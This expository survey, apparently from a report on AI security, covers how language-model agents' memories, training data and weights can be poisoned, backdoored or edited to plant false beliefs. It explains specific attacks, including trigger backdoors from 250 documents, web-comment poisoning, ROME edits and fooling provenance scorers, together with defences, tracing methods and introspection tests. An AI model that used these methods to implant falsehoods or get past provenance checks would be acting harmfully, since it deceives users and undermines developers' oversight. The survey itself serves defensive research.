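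Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies two more ways to disguise where text came from. An attacker may supply text that a trusted tool then returns, or plant several notes that appear to confirm one another.

Signing each note does not solve the problem, because the assistant really did write the summary and its signature is genuine. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tested signatures against three kinds of poisoning. They stopped notes from writers whose keys the system did not recognise, but not poisoned notes stored under the assistant's own key or notes the assistant had composed from poisoned sources. When the researchers added a record of the earlier entries each note drew on, the system stopped all three.

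This test of the mechanism was scripted and used no live model, but Ouyang and Hou also ran small tests with live models. In one, a model saved a summary of an outside document, then read the summary in a later session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the unauthorised action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence, and in none with the full system. In six banking tasks, the researchers had told the agent to trust workflow records. Every attack on these tasks succeeded when the defence used only signatures, but none did when it also kept a record of ancestry.

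### Five summaries and one source

The record of ancestry also prevents a claim from gaining support through repetition. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, give every record a type, such as observation, quotation, interpretation or model-generated text, and a list of parents. They then trace each record back to its original sources, which they call its roots:

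- If a record has no parents, its only root is itself.
- If it has parents, its roots are all the roots of its parents.

Suppose a web page gives 450°F as the right temperature for cakes. An assistant summarises the page, then summarises its summary, and continues until it has five notes. The first note's only root is the page, and each later note inherits its root from the one before, so all five agreeing notes have the same single source.

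If a page is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no claims, treating the five notes drawn from it as independent reports would multiply the odds of a claim by 9⁵, or 59,049, when the correct factor is 9. Tracing the notes to their roots corrects this only if the list of parents is complete, and it cannot reveal that two roots share a hidden author.

*PerMIT* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the people and programs that approve a stored claim. A claim needs approvals from more verified identities than an attacker could control, and repeating the claim does not count as approval. Honest reviewers can still approve a falsehood.

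Showing the model these labels as text isn't enough. Alpay and Alpay gave a very small model, with half a billion parameters, 32 invented cases about matters such as whether someone had agreed to join a club. They asked a yes-or-no question about each case twice, with the options in a different order each time. They then added copies of a generated summary that contradicted the original record. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 64.

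| What the model read | No false summary | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records without labels | 37 | 36 | 28 |
| Records with types and parents | 45 | 34 | 32 |
| Records after software removed the summaries | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The labels helped until a false summary appeared. With five copies of it, the model with labels did no better than chance, even though each copy listed the original record as its parent. The score in the last row is steady by design, because the model received the same prompt each time. A larger model might follow the labels more reliably, but software that removes the summaries does not depend on the model's judgment.

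Xu and colleagues use a less drastic rule, under which a note can stay in memory but each claim in it has only as much authority as its least trusted source. Before the assistant acts, software checks which notes support the action. An outside source is enough for looking something up, but a purchase or password change requires the user's recorded confirmation. With correct labels, this check stopped every unauthorised high-risk action in their tests and still allowed the confirmed ones.

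Following a claim through several rewrites can require judgment, since a model may have twenty notes in view and use only two. Ouyang and Hou therefore tried scoring each earlier note's influence on a new one from 0 to 1. An untrusted note passes on its label only if its score is above a threshold. In one of their simulations, the score starts at 0.9 for the first summary and falls by 30% with each rewrite, reaching 0.31 at the fourth and 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the label reaches the fourth summary but not the fifth. Their system treats a note as trusted if no earlier note scores above the threshold, so a false claim could lose its untrusted label after enough rewrites. Passing on the label from every untrusted note in view avoids this but marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

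### Authority to command and authority to inform

A baker who looks up a recipe online gives the website some authority to inform, such as by supplying an oven temperature, but no authority to command actions such as ordering flour or sending emails. Defences against prompt injection mainly control the authority to command.

Louck builds the distinction into the assistant's memory. Each item belongs to one of three classes, "none", "inform" or "act", according to its origin. Only items from the user or a trusted tool can support a payment, a change of settings or a transfer of data by themselves. An untrusted item can support one of these actions if the user approves that exact action, or if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the crucial detail. For example, a company's own register and its bank might both confirm an account number.

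The permission can be narrower still. Under a rule from Ouyang and Hou, a trusted bill may determine who receives a payment, but an outside to-do list in the same conversation may not. When an attacker's account number appears in the payment order, the software replaces it with the number from the bill.

None of this prevents the assistant from believing a false statement. In the flour example, the supplier's page can give a false price, and the manager will receive it even though no attacker has altered the plan. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that attackers can mislead an assistant without injecting instructions, by supplying false or biased information that defences that look for hidden commands will miss.

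*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that write compliance documents from technical source material. The models were fairly good at resisting instructions to override their task, but attacks that falsified information succeeded nearly 100% of the time against most of them, and almost half the time against Claude Sonnet, the most resistant model. These attacks told the model that a detail was wrong and needed changing, as a genuine correction would.

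Louck accepts this limit. The guarantee covers actions with direct consequences, but an assistant may use untrusted notes in an answer if it shows where they came from. Showing the source helps a reader who checks it. But when the assistant's job is to give advice, the harm comes from the answer, as when a baker reads the wrong temperature, "450°F", and turns up the oven.

### Limiting how far an untrusted claim can change a belief

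Software could deny untrusted material any influence on answers, but the assistant would then have little use for a web search. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a compromise for stored facts. The system gives each possible value of a fact a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. It sets the reliability of a new report to

*r* = min(score for origin, score for wording)

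Confident wording therefore cannot raise a report's reliability score above the limit for its channel. Without such a limit, an attacker can easily inflate the score by wording a false report confidently. When Singh phrased a false claim as confirmed and verified, the system gave it a reliability of 0.96.

In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact, then up to 50 false reports arrived from a channel with a limit of 0.2. The fact survived all 400 trials with 50 false reports. A system that kept the latest report and one that followed the majority both switched to the falsehood every time.

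The arithmetic shows why the protection works and when it fails. For a fact with two possible values, each report of reliability *r* multiplies the odds by *r*/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5 or less, this factor is at most 1, so no number of reports can establish the claim. If *r* is 0.55, fifty reports multiply the odds by about 23,000, enough to outweigh four reports of reliability 0.9, which together multiply them by 6,561. The protection also failed in the simulation when the channel's limit rose above roughly 0.55.

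Under this rule, a report with a reliability below 0.5 counts as evidence against its own claim, even if the claim is true. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a reliability limit of 0.3, average accuracy on conflicting reports fell from 100% to 54%.

### Genuine signatures and wrong labels

A valid signature shows who signed a statement, but the signer can be mistaken. Alpay and Alpay compare two possible worlds to prove that checking the signature alone cannot settle whether the statement is true. Suppose a publisher signs a recipe that gives 450°F. The temperature is right in one world and a misprint in the other, but the signed text and the keys are identical, so any program that checks only these will give the same answer in both. Such a program also couldn't detect a lie signed by a developer with a genuine key.

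A signature lets a model use what it knows about a source. Suppose a publisher is right 90% of the time about yes-or-no claims, and a page under its name has a 50% chance of being forged by someone who would make the claim whether or not it was true. The claim would appear on the page with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.55 if it is false, so seeing it there multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7. A valid signature rules out forgery and raises the multiplier to 9. The signature can't raise it higher because the publisher is still wrong 10% of the time.

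Labels have a similar weakness, since somebody has to assign them correctly. Singh's system failed completely when a trusted tool passed on an attacker's report and the report received the tool's higher limit. Keeping the report's original limit would have prevented this, but Singh only simulated the tracking this requires. Louck's system marks a tool's output as untrusted if anything untrusted went into it. This rule cannot help when an attacker controls the tool, or when a company lists an unreliable supplier as a trusted source. Louck requires two independent confirmations partly to reduce the damage from one bad channel.

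### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops standard attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied it. Zhang and colleagues tested their defence against two attacks that had full access to the model's weights and adjusted their wording over 2,000 steps. Both attacks succeeded about half the time against the original Llama-3-8B and less than 2% of the time against the version with origin labels. Against a version with the same training but no labels, one succeeded about 3% of the time and the other about 20%. These results are encouraging for one small model, but both attacks changed only the wording, and neither involved trying to get false text into a class that the application trusts.

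Louck's tests included an attacker who knows how the system works and adds fake confirmations to a planted note. Neither this attacker nor any other caused an unauthorised action across eight leading models. Attacks that disguised the origin of a note succeeded up to 68% of the time against other types of defence. *PerMIT* cautions that one of those defences, which Louck modelled on CaMeL and a similar system, treated everything in memory as trusted. Its failures therefore do not show that every system of that kind would fail.

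Ouyang and Hou describe an attack on one version of their design, which uses a second language model to score how much each earlier entry influenced a new note. If an untrusted entry contains text that leads this model to give it a low score, the new note loses its warning label. They present the entries to the scoring model as quoted data and limit their length, but accept that some risk remains.

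In all three cases, the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks. An outside attacker could look for a channel already labelled as trusted, for instance by changing a price in a supplier's database that the bakery's software relies on.

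## The view that people must guard the training data and the weights

According to the fourth view, people have to decide which changes to a model's weights are acceptable, because the model has no chance to refuse them. A model that reads a web page can doubt it, and software can keep the page away from important decisions. Fine-tuning works differently. Software shows the model some text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights:

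new weights = old weights − *η*∇*L*

Here *L* is the prediction error, ∇*L* is its gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest), and *η* is a small number that scales the step. The rule has no term for the model's assessment of the text, and the step is larger when the model gives the text a low probability. If the model gives the next word a probability *p*, the step raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. For the word "450°F", that factor is 0.98 if the model gives it a probability of 2%, and 0.1 if the model gives it 90%.

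A model's existing knowledge makes implausible claims harder to implant, but an attacker can overcome some of this resistance by adding more documents to the training data. An attacker who edits the weights directly doesn't need the model to read anything. A developer can have a model review documents before using them for training, but people decide whether to run the review and what to do with the result. People can also examine the weights or test the model after training.

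### How much planted text is enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controlled. If an attack required a certain share, large models would be fairly safe, since even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

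They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and planted documents in which a trigger phrase came before a stretch of gibberish. They aimed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

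Implanting a false belief probably takes more text than implanting a backdoor. Thousands of recipes contradict a false oven temperature, but clean documents never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't teach the model any other response to it. Slocum and colleagues needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact, though they were fine-tuning a finished model, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German.

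An outsider must also get the documents past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, and ran the pages through the filters of an open training dataset. Three probabilities multiply to give the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

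0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training data would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The actual success rate may be lower, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show.

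Filters of this kind remove spam and badly written text. They mostly evaluate whole documents and don't check whether a claim is true or whether a visitor added it to someone else's page. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training documents. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

The planted comments had much less effect once models had been trained to be assistants. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without them. After ordinary instruction training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The larger models lost more of the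 effect than the smaller ones. These were mild brand preferences, which may be easier to remove than a detailed false story.

### Repeating falsehoods in later training

Developers often keep a model up to date by training it further on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used this kind of training to attack 52 facts that almost everyone agrees on, such as which striped animal is related to the horse. They replaced each right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "okapi" instead of "zebra", and wrote the false versions in styles from news reports to forum posts. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of false and clean examples.

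When 10% of the examples were false, the models gave the planted answer 21% to 28% of the time. At 50%, most models gave it more than 60% of the time, and at 90% or more, the models gave it 79% to 91% of the time. Larger models were not consistently safer. Ambiguous answers became rarer as the share of false examples rose, from 35% to 15% in the 3-billion-parameter model, so the models were adopting the falsehoods and not just becoming confused.

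Churina and colleagues also examined how one poisoned model processed the zebra question layer by layer. The model still favoured "zebra" in the early layers and switched to "okapi" at about the ninth. It therefore retained traces of the right answer, even though it no longer gave that answer.

The lowest share the researchers tested was 10%, and few outsiders could supply that much of a large developer's data. The danger is greater for a company that updates a model on a small collection of its own documents, because one bad supplier might provide a tenth of the text.

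### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A cautious developer might test a suspect batch of data by training a model on that batch alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test can miss a backdoor that appears when a model is trained on the batch together with the rest of the data.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German words, but a second model with the same starting weights can pick up the first model's habits from faint statistical patterns in such lists. When trained on these lists alone, the second model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on both sets answered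 in German in 72.0% of tests when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

In the first set of lists, the name and the task always appear together, so training cannot separate their effects and mostly links the German habit to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model, in which the share of the habit that passes to the new model is

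*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

(This *L* is unrelated to the prediction error above.) There are *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone pass on about 3% of the habit. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises this to about 76%.

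The same thing happened with text that contained no hidden signal. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on 600 answers giving obsolete bird names, 8.1% of its replies to Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. After they added clean examples with current bird names, 71.9% did. None of the experiments planted a specific false fact, and the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so nobody knows how often the effect occurs in commercial training.

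Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising tags and templates that identify where data came from, because a model could learn to treat them as triggers. This advice conflicts with labelling each document with its web address, which can help a model learn which sources are reliable.

### Testing the model afterwards

A developer who cannot be sure of the training data can ask the finished model direct questions. Tian and Rizoiu tested how much this reveals (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026). They trained eight models on repeated false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and matching models on the true versions.

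They then used each model's answers in a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities by asking the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The program always chose the city that best fitted the answers, so only the model's answers could change the result. In direct tests, the models trained on falsehoods preferred the planted capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, training on falsehoods raised the rate at which the program picked the planted city by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The training text was repetitive, which may explain why the models seldom applied the false facts.

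A direct question can also make a model look safer than it is. In one test with fewer false statements, a small model's answers led the program to pick the planted city on 63 boards where the truthfully trained model's answers had led it to the right city. On 26 of those boards, the small model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. Training on the true facts again restored the direct answers but did not fully repair the decisions.

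Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem with real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire offences and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of 36 answers from models trained on the posts, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 from models trained on corrected versions. The claim often appeared without the inflated number, so an auditor who checked only for "183" would have missed most cases.

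### What an edit does to the weights

A direct edit leaves a more regular pattern than training does. The editing method ROME treats one matrix in the network, *W*, as a lookup table. A vector *k* stands for the subject, such as cake baking, and the product *Wk* leads the later layers to the answer. To change the answer, the editor chooses a new output *v* that leads to 450°F and adds a second matrix to the first. In its simplest form, the edit is

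*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*), which is *v*. A subject whose vector is at right angles to *k* gives the same output as before. (ROME's full formula also uses statistics from ordinary text to reduce the effect on other subjects.)

Suppose *W* has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and cake baking has the vector (1, 0). The original output is (2, 0), and the editor wants (2, 3). The difference is (0, 3), so the edit adds a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (3, 0), and the new matrix has rows (2, 0) and (3, 1). The vector (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), but a subject that overlaps with cake baking and has the vector (1, 1) now gives (2, 4) instead of (2, 1).

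Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of *k*, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Mathematicians can write any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest, using a method called singular value decomposition:

*W*′ = *σ*₁*a*₁*b*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*a*₂*b*₂ᵀ + *σ*₃*a*₃*b*₃ᵀ + …

Each number *σ* measures the strength of one piece. An edit has to be strong to override the old answer, so it tends to appear among the first few pieces.

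### Editing as an attack

Youssef and colleagues' position paper describes how an attacker could edit a bank's model so that it approved any loan application containing a certain phrase. It also reviews experiments by others. In one, inserting one biased sentence about a group made a model more biased about other groups too. In another, edited models convinced unedited ones of false claims during conversations, and the claims lasted longer when the models used records of those conversations as a reference.

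*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,863 test cases for malicious edits, covering misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour. Editing the weights of Llama 3 8B with ROME raised how often the model gave the planted answer from 22% to 99%. The model applied the planted claim to related questions 58% of the time.

Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious edits are hard to detect because they leave the model's general abilities largely intact. This conclusion fits poorly with their own measure of side effects, which is how far answers on unrelated subjects stay the same. For ROME and a similar method, MEMIT, that measure was only 37% to 50% across three models. Someone who could compare the edited model's answers with the original's would have a good chance of noticing a change.

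### Tracing and reversing an edit

Users of an open model may not have the unedited original to compare it with. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed methods that use only the edited weights. To trace an edit, they collected 600 altered matrices and trained another part of the network to produce each planted answer when its matrix was in place. The input was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the answer had to come from the matrix. The trained system could then produce the planted answer from a new altered matrix without being given the question.

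To reverse an edit, they removed the strongest pieces of the matrix. The table shows results for ROME edits, using the number of removed pieces that worked best for each model.

| Model | Planted answer correctly named | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
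| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Reversal worked best on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, where the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces. The method removed planted answers more often than it restored the original ones, so a model could end up giving a third answer. On standard tests of general ability, the reversed Llama 3 did about as well as the edited one.

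Later work helps explain why the original answer can come back. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, searched for weights that many different edits depend on. For each combination of model and editing method, they trained one mask that set between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer to zero. On edits not used in training, the masks made the models prefer the original answer again in 68% to 82% of cases.

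The old fact must still have been in the network, but ROME had hidden it by making the new answer extremely strong. GPT2-XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, and after editing it gave the planted ones 0.87. The later layers attended so strongly to the new signal that they no longer retrieved the old fact. Holmov and colleagues argue that this also explains why edits often fail to carry over to related facts. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

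### Whether an edit was honest

These methods can show that someone edited a model and what answer the edit produced, but they cannot show whether the person was honest. Suppose a developer finds that a model has learned the wrong baking temperature, 450°F, and edits it to 350°F. An attacker edits another model from 350°F to 450°F. The same formula produces both changes, and the old answer may remain in the weights of both models. An investigator who recovers the two temperatures still needs to know something about baking to tell which edit was the correction.

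Most of the tests don't compare legitimate edits with adversarial ones. The main experiments on tracing, reversal and masks used CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements, so every edit the researchers found was one they would want to remove. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) explicitly aims to detect any edit, because a separate check for each kind of misuse would need its own data and models.

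The closest attempt to separate harmful edits from harmless ones is *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024). Its benchmark contains five types of harmful edit and one type of benign factual update. All eight classifiers tested told the types apart reasonably well, even for edits from unfamiliar sources. Such a classifier is useful when the content shows the harm, as with an edit that makes a model produce insults. But for an ordinary fact, such as an oven temperature, an honest update and a malicious one can look the same.

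Removing every edit would also undo the honest ones. If a developer has updated the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz and an attacker has changed the oven temperature, a complete reversal brings back Scholz. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, weaken only the parts of the strongest pieces that support the edits chosen for removal. In one test on GPT2-XL, this selective method preserved the edited model's answers for 74% of the edits that should have stayed, compared with 21% for removing the strongest pieces entirely. But someone has to choose which edits to remove before using the method.

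A developer can spot unauthorised edits more easily if it keeps a list of its own. If it has made no edits, any sign of one is suspicious, and if it has made ten, an investigator can compare them with whatever the tracing method finds. Some of the authorised edits could still be false.

### Signed weights and records of training data

Developers can prevent some of these attacks by signing a short fingerprint of the weights file, called a hash. Anyone who downloads the model can compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an edited copy cannot pass as the original. This works only if users do this check and know whose key to expect.

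Signatures help less when people publish modified models openly. A signature on an "improved" version of a popular model identifies who made it but doesn't show what they changed. Youssef and colleagues note that the platforms that host these models don't check what changed either. A platform could repeat the stated training and compare the results, but this would be expensive and might not reproduce the weights exactly.

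Records of training data help developers trace a problem to its source. A useful record would list each document's hash, where and when the developer collected it, and which models trained on it. If a baking forum turned out to be full of planted posts, the developer could find every document from that forum and every model trained on them. Graf and colleagues suggest using similar information before training. Developers could filter visitors' comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find new comments. Given the results of Clarke and colleagues, a record should also cover the full data mixture, because a batch that is harmless in one training set may create a backdoor in another.

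A genuine signature on weights, like one on text, doesn't show that the content is true. The signature is valid even if the developer unknowingly trained on posts that recommend 450°F, or if an employee secretly edited the weights before the developer signed them. A complete record of the training data can lead a reviewer to the posts, but the reviewer must still check the temperature against a cookbook or another source that the attacker could not have changed.

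## Whether a model can tell which of its beliefs were implanted

A model cannot prevent a change to its weights as it happens, but it might detect the change afterwards. Outside auditors can sometimes find an edit in the weights or infer the subject of fine-tuning from a model's activations. If the model could do this itself, it could warn a baker that it had learned the 450°F temperature in an unusual way. This would require an implanted claim to leave some difference inside the network that the model could report. The difference would also have to depend on whether the claim is false, or the warning would apply equally to honest corrections.

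### What probes read in an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues began with an ordinary truth probe. It takes the activations at the last token of a statement, treats them as a list of numbers *a*, and computes

Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *a* + *b*)))

Training chooses *w* and *b* to separate known true statements from known false ones. The researchers trained the probe on 200 simple statements about categories, such as whether a certain Colombian airline is a company. They then ran it on the true and false answers to questions about each implanted fact, and counted how often it labeled the true answer false and the false answer true.

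For most kinds of fact, the probe usually classified the implanted answer as true and the model's original answer as false after fine-tuning. Egregious facts were again the exception. The probe also classified a claim as true when it was merely placed in a system prompt, although prompted models readily gave up such claims when challenged. When the researchers added a warning that the model had learned something false, the probe's belief readings fell further for prompted claims than for fine-tuned ones.

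It is unclear what the probe detects in a prompted model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt which seems to make a model lie may instead change what it believes in that conversation. If so, the probe is correctly detecting a short-lived belief. If the model is only playing along, the probe is measuring something else, perhaps which answer the context supports. Telling these cases apart would require examples where researchers know what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues argue that this is very hard to establish.

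Slocum and colleagues also devised a stricter test. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The training data included implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so the probes could use any feature that such falsehoods share. The probes detected most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

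Anthropic takes high accuracy on such a test as a sign that the network still "knows" the real answer, and a high error rate as a sign that it believes the false one. The second inference is weaker because the probe only adds up activations with fixed weights, so it can miss a more complicated difference or one peculiar to a single fact. Even so, the false claims it missed were plausible reports of recent events, which a model can least easily check against its other knowledge.

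### Why a detectable difference need not mean disbelief

A successful probe is also hard to interpret, because the implanted facts all came from invented documents that the model read late in its training. The model could represent these facts differently because the documents were invented or because it read them late, and still treat the facts as true. The implanted true facts controlled for this, since a probe that relied on signs of synthetic training would have flagged them too. When the researchers left these true facts out of the probe's training, it caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff. Fine-tuning therefore leaves traces unrelated to whether a claim is false.

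To see what a strict probe was using, Slocum and colleagues broke *w* down into features, which are patterns of activation that respond to recognisable kinds of text. Some were unsurprising, such as those for conspiracy theories and false geography. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, and counted towards "false". Features for normal or cautious things counted towards "true". The researchers suspect that the features for normal and cautious things reflect the style of the invented documents, which called their claims surprising far more often than web pages do. The probe might therefore also give a true report of a surprising discovery a lower truth score.

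A clever model that knew how people implant facts might still use such traces of synthetic training to infer that a belief was probably false, even if it seemed right. Slocum and colleagues tested this by training one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about the technique before implanting the facts, and by putting the post in the system prompt of another set. Neither step weakened the false beliefs.

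When asked, the original Llama model rated the fake documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Training also weakened the suspicion that might have helped the models detect it. The fine-tuned models rated the documents about their own false fact as more realistic than the original model had, and for some of the plausible facts, as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

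### Signs of rejection in the middle layers

Sutradhar and Roger looked for a more direct sign of disbelief by checking whether words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in a model's internal activity as it reads a claim. Their tool, a Jacobian lens, translates activations from the middle of the network into the form they take in the final layer, where they correspond to words. At each layer, the researchers counted how many of the ten strongest words were on a list of English and Chinese terms for falsehood and error. The table gives the average count over the middle layers of Qwen3-8B just after it read a fact in its prompt.

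| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on one false fact | False facts taught to other models | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True, in the tag | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False, in the tag | 0.013 |

The fine-tuned models responded to their implanted falsehoods as the original model responded to truths, but they still reacted to other people's falsehoods. This measure therefore showed no sign of a hidden objection. The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so it might have stopped working once fine-tuning changed the network. They fitted new lenses to the fine-tuned models and got the same results.

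But the measure has weaknesses. In a separate test with false statements outside the tag, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in models trained to believe the tag, so the training may have weakened their reaction to falsehoods in prompts generally. The counts also did not consistently predict behaviour. After reinforcement learning, the model gave up facts with higher counts more often when challenged, but before that stage the two were unrelated.

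### Asking the model what it learned

The simplest audit is to ask the model which of its beliefs were implanted. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something false through fine-tuning and asked what it might be. Models trained only on the invented documents sometimes named the right subject. In one example, the model suggested emerging medical research and mentioned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. One of the false facts was about this drug.

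The researchers then told the models that the information had been true. The models named the implanted subject about as often as before. If they had detected that the claim was false, they should have named it more often when asked for a falsehood. The researchers concluded that the subject was simply salient, because thousands of documents on one topic make a model likely to bring it up.

Salience is also easy to reduce. The web pages and fixed tag in the researchers' full recipe removed almost all of the models' ability to name the subject in a single answer, but did not greatly weaken the belief. An attacker fine-tuning a model could use the same methods.

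Two other ways of asking worked better. In one, a second model that did not know the fact interviewed the first for four turns and helped it work out what it had learned. In the other, the researchers asked the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, and it often named the implanted one. The invented documents had repeatedly described the claim as surprising, so the model had probably learned that description too. An attacker could avoid this by writing documents that treat 450°F as common knowledge. The model could also answer the question with a legitimate belief about a surprising discovery.

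### Damage to the sense of what is real

A model that audits itself has to judge its beliefs with the same network that someone has altered. As Sutradhar and Roger found, fine-tuning on one false fact can make a model readier to accept invented things, such as the mineral orrenite, as real. To measure the damage, they paired 24 invented names with real things of the same type, such as the made-up Casparian Prize with the Abel Prize. For each name, they compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the model's next word:

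*p* = Pr("real") / (Pr("real") + Pr("fictional"))

The separation score is the average *p* for the real things minus the average for the invented ones. A score of 1 means the model distinguishes them perfectly, and 0 means it does not distinguish them at all.

The original model scored 0.938. The 25 models that had each learned one false fact from documents averaged 0.620, and the model trained to believe its tag scored 0.842. On famous fictions such as Hogwarts, the 25 models still averaged 0.925, compared with 0.992 for the original. The 25 models still recognised most fictions they had learned about, but they doubted unfamiliar names less than before.

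An attacker's false story may well contain unfamiliar names, like the fictitious Dr. Elena Marconi in the Fibonacci story, so a model with this damage could be easier to fool again, though the researchers did not test that. They also turned reasoning off and read only one word of the answer, so a model allowed to reason might do better. The tag-trained model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics did not fall, which suggests that a developer who ran only such tests could miss this kind of damage.

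### Noticing a change in activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can notice when a concept is injected into their processing. To get the concept of capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on a comparison text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected "thought".

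Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* reports a false alarm rate of about zero for both models. In the capital letters example, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected any of its words, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own output.

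Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it depends on the internal state through an internal route. A model's report that it keeps mentioning ovens may be useful, but it doesn't meet this criterion if it is based on the conversation, since anyone reading the conversation could report the same thing. The model's answers in the four-turn interviews about implanted facts may also have been based on the conversation.

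Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing a planted belief. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. It had apparently checked the word against its earlier activations, so someone who could alter both could make it accept a planted word as its own. Fine-tuning on a false fact might have a similar effect, since it changes both what a model says and the internal activity that leads up to it.

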